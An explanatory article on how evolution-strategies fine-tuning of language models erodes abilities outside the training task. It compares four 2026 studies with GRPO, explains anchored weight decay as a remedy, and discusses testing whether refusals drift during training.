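ES also reduced the model's accuracy on tasks it had learned earlier in the sequence. Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% after the fourth task, averaged over three runs, while with GRPO it stayed near 70%. In a single run with Llama, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose slightly with GRPO. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell more with ES when each task had 300 updates instead of 100.

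### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi and colleagues warned in January 2026 that training with ES can erode a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy held steady with GRPO. ES moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did, and they attributed the forgetting to the size and density of these changes.

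In August 2026, Ba and colleagues reported that a model can move far during training without losing other abilities. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but mostly kept their scores on tasks outside training. They suggest that the earlier result came from overfitting to a small training set.

*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) came between the two and used a wider range of training tasks and tests. The paper comes from the AI lab of Cognizant, a technology company, where Qiu and colleagues also developed their version of ES. The table compares the four studies.

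| Study | Models | Training | Tests outside training | Effect of ES on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | one, 1.5 billion weights | 200 Countdown problems | HellaSwag | fell about 10% |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* | two, 3 and 4 billion | four tasks in turn, 200 problems each | MMLU and IFEval | −3.7 and +2.2 points |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | four, 1.5 to 7 billion | 200 problems from one of three tasks | six tasks | median −2.5 points |
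| Ba and colleagues | four, 1.5 to 7 billion | one or two passes through a mathematics dataset | four or five tasks | −0.5 to +1.5 points on average |

The last row shows results for a single attempt at each question, where GRPO did better than ES on the outside tasks for all four models. ES did better when the model had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. For safety, the single-attempt figure is usually closer to what a user sees.

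Ba and colleagues' models also appear to have drifted less. In the three they trained on GSM8K, about 93% of the changed weights moved by 0.0015 or less. If the changes follow a bell curve, as they would in a random walk, a typical weight moved by about 0.0008, compared with 0.002 for 500 updates at the settings Dailey and colleagues used. Damage from random movement grows roughly with the square of its size, so these models should have had about a sixth as much damage. They also had less to learn. The largest model's GSM8K score went from 91.8% to 91.0% with ES, whereas Countdown training often adds 40 points or more.

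When Ba and colleagues reset the many small weight changes to zero and kept the few large ones, accuracy on the training task barely fell. This shows that most of the movement is unnecessary for the task. They conclude that the gains depend on a sparse subset of updates, but a random walk would leave much the same pattern of a few large changes and many small ones. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the largest 7.5% of changes made up 41% of the squared distance, compared with 37% if the changes followed a bell curve.

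Overfitting to a small training set can't fully explain the forgetting, because the forgetting also varies with population size. Schweighofer and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a fixed set of 200 Countdown problems and changed only the population size. With 30 perturbed models, average accuracy on six other tasks fell by 5.2 points. With 128 it fell by 0.6, and with 256 it rose by 0.3. This pattern is consistent with the random-walk formula, which predicts less drift from a larger population.

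They also argue that the losses are temporary. In the run they plot, HellaSwag accuracy dropped 8 points in the first 300 updates and had recovered by the end. But across three runs it finished 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so recovery is not reliable. Some of the swings may come from how answers are scored. The scorer takes the first digit from 0 to 3 anywhere in the response, so a model that began to write out its reasoning could score lower without losing any ability.

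GRPO can cause forgetting too. When Schweighofer and colleagues trained the same model on ProofWriter, a logic task, GRPO lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 10.1 points on average and ES lowered it by 0.3. Across all their settings, though, the median change on tasks other than the training task was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. Overall, the evidence suggests that ES does weaken other abilities, and that the loss depends on the training task and grows with drift.

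### Pulling the weights back

The remedy that Schweighofer and colleagues propose is anchored weight decay (AWD). After each ES update, the trainer moves the weights a small part of the way back to the original weights θ₀:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. With their values, λ = 10 and α = 0.0005, each update removes 0.5% of the accumulated change. The squared distance levels off at about 100 updates' worth, where the pull removes as much as each update adds. After 500 updates, the distance should be about 44% of what it would have been without the pull. Raising the population from 30 to 128 instead should reduce it to 48%. In their measurements, the two approaches ended at similar distances.

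A second version moves each weight back toward its original value by a fixed 0.000005 per update and stops when the weight reaches that value. The table gives the changes in accuracy after Countdown training, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Countdown | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES, N = 30 | +45.3 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −5.2 |
| ES, N = 30, proportional pull | +43.8 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
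| ES, N = 30, fixed pull | +44.3 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| ES, N = 128 | +48.6 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| ES, N = 256 | +48.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| GRPO | +46.9 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +0.5 |

Both versions removed most of the average loss, and the same settings also worked on Llama 3.2 3B without further tuning. The pull slows useful weight changes as well as drift, so the model learned the puzzle slightly less well. Larger populations preserved performance on the other tasks and improved Countdown accuracy, but a population of 128 needs more than four times as many evaluations. AWD added only 1% to 2% to the running time, because the computer can keep the original weights in main memory and copy them to the GPU one layer at a time.

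Cognizant's June 2026 announcement of the work, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting*, describes forgetting on reasoning tasks with checkable answers as "now largely addressed". This is a fair description of the average result, but Qwen still lost about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, under both forms of AWD.

Even with AWD, the ES weights ended more than ten times as far from the original weights as the GRPO weights did, yet the KL divergence on outside tasks was about the same for both methods. Schweighofer and colleagues infer that undirected movement, rather than distance itself, causes forgetting. This agrees with the finding that GRPO's direction does more harm per unit of distance.

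Two further remedies follow from the formula. Stopping after 200 updates instead of 500 cuts the expected squared drift by 60%, and in the experiment of Abdi and colleagues it would have lowered Countdown accuracy very little. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates halves the squared drift while keeping the total movement along a steady gradient the same. This takes as much compute as doubling the population, and rounding can erase very small steps.

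Replay, a common remedy in ordinary fine-tuning, mixes examples of older tasks into the training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as simple and effective, and reports using it to adapt a large open model. An ES trainer could similarly add prompts from other tasks to the score, which would then no longer be flat along directions that matter for those tasks. This protects only the tasks the trainer includes, while AWD restrains every weight equally and doesn't require choosing tasks.

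### Safeguards outside the scored prompts

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* also notes that forgetting can appear as misalignment or weaker safety, not just as lost skills. Safeguards can drift for the same reason as any other ability that the score doesn't measure. For example, a trainer using ES to improve a coding agent might score only whether its programs pass their tests. Weight changes that make the model more willing to explain how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi would not affect that score, so training would not counteract them.

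Safety training has the same problem if its prompts are narrow. Suppose the score covers only requests for help with hacking. Refusals of those requests improve, while refusals of requests about weapons or self-harm may drift in either direction without the drift appearing in the training curve.

None of the four studies measured refusals, attack success rates or any other safety behaviour after ES training on an unrelated task. Their tests of other abilities all have answers or rules that a program can check. The closest to a safety test is IFEval, where scores improved after ES training. Schweighofer and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether AWD preserves alignment or safety, and Cognizant says this is the next phase of its research.

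Indirect evidence is mixed on whether drift weakens refusals. Random noise in the weights can weaken them, as it did for Llama in the rounding experiments, and most of an ES model's drift is equivalent to such noise. But a random walk will mostly miss the few directions on which refusals may depend.

A trainer can estimate the risk before training. The expected change per weight is α√(T/N), or 0.002 in the example at the start. Adding random noise of that size to the original model and measuring its refusals would show roughly what drift alone would do. If refusals weaken noticeably, the trainer could use a larger population, fewer updates or AWD.

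This check would miss the systematic part of the update. A task that always rewards an answer may teach a model to answer everything, and a larger population would not prevent that. AWD might not prevent it either, since even a very small change to the weights, in certain directions, can change behaviour a great deal. GRPO carries the same risk.

The trained model needs its own safety tests at several points in training, because performance on outside tasks can fall and recover within a run. Testing each model on about 1,100 prompts gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 2% to 4%. Ten checkpoints would require 11,000 responses. That is less than 0.4% of the 3 million responses generated in a run of 500 updates, if each update uses 30 perturbed models, each answering 200 prompts.

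An experiment could separate the two causes by training separate copies of one chat model on Countdown with plain ES, ES with AWD, and GRPO, then comparing how often they refuse harmful and harmless requests. It should also include untrained copies with added random noise of the same length as the ES drift. If the ES model and the noisy copies lose refusals at the same rate, drift is the cause, and a larger population or AWD should help. If the ES model loses more, training on Countdown has made it more compliant.
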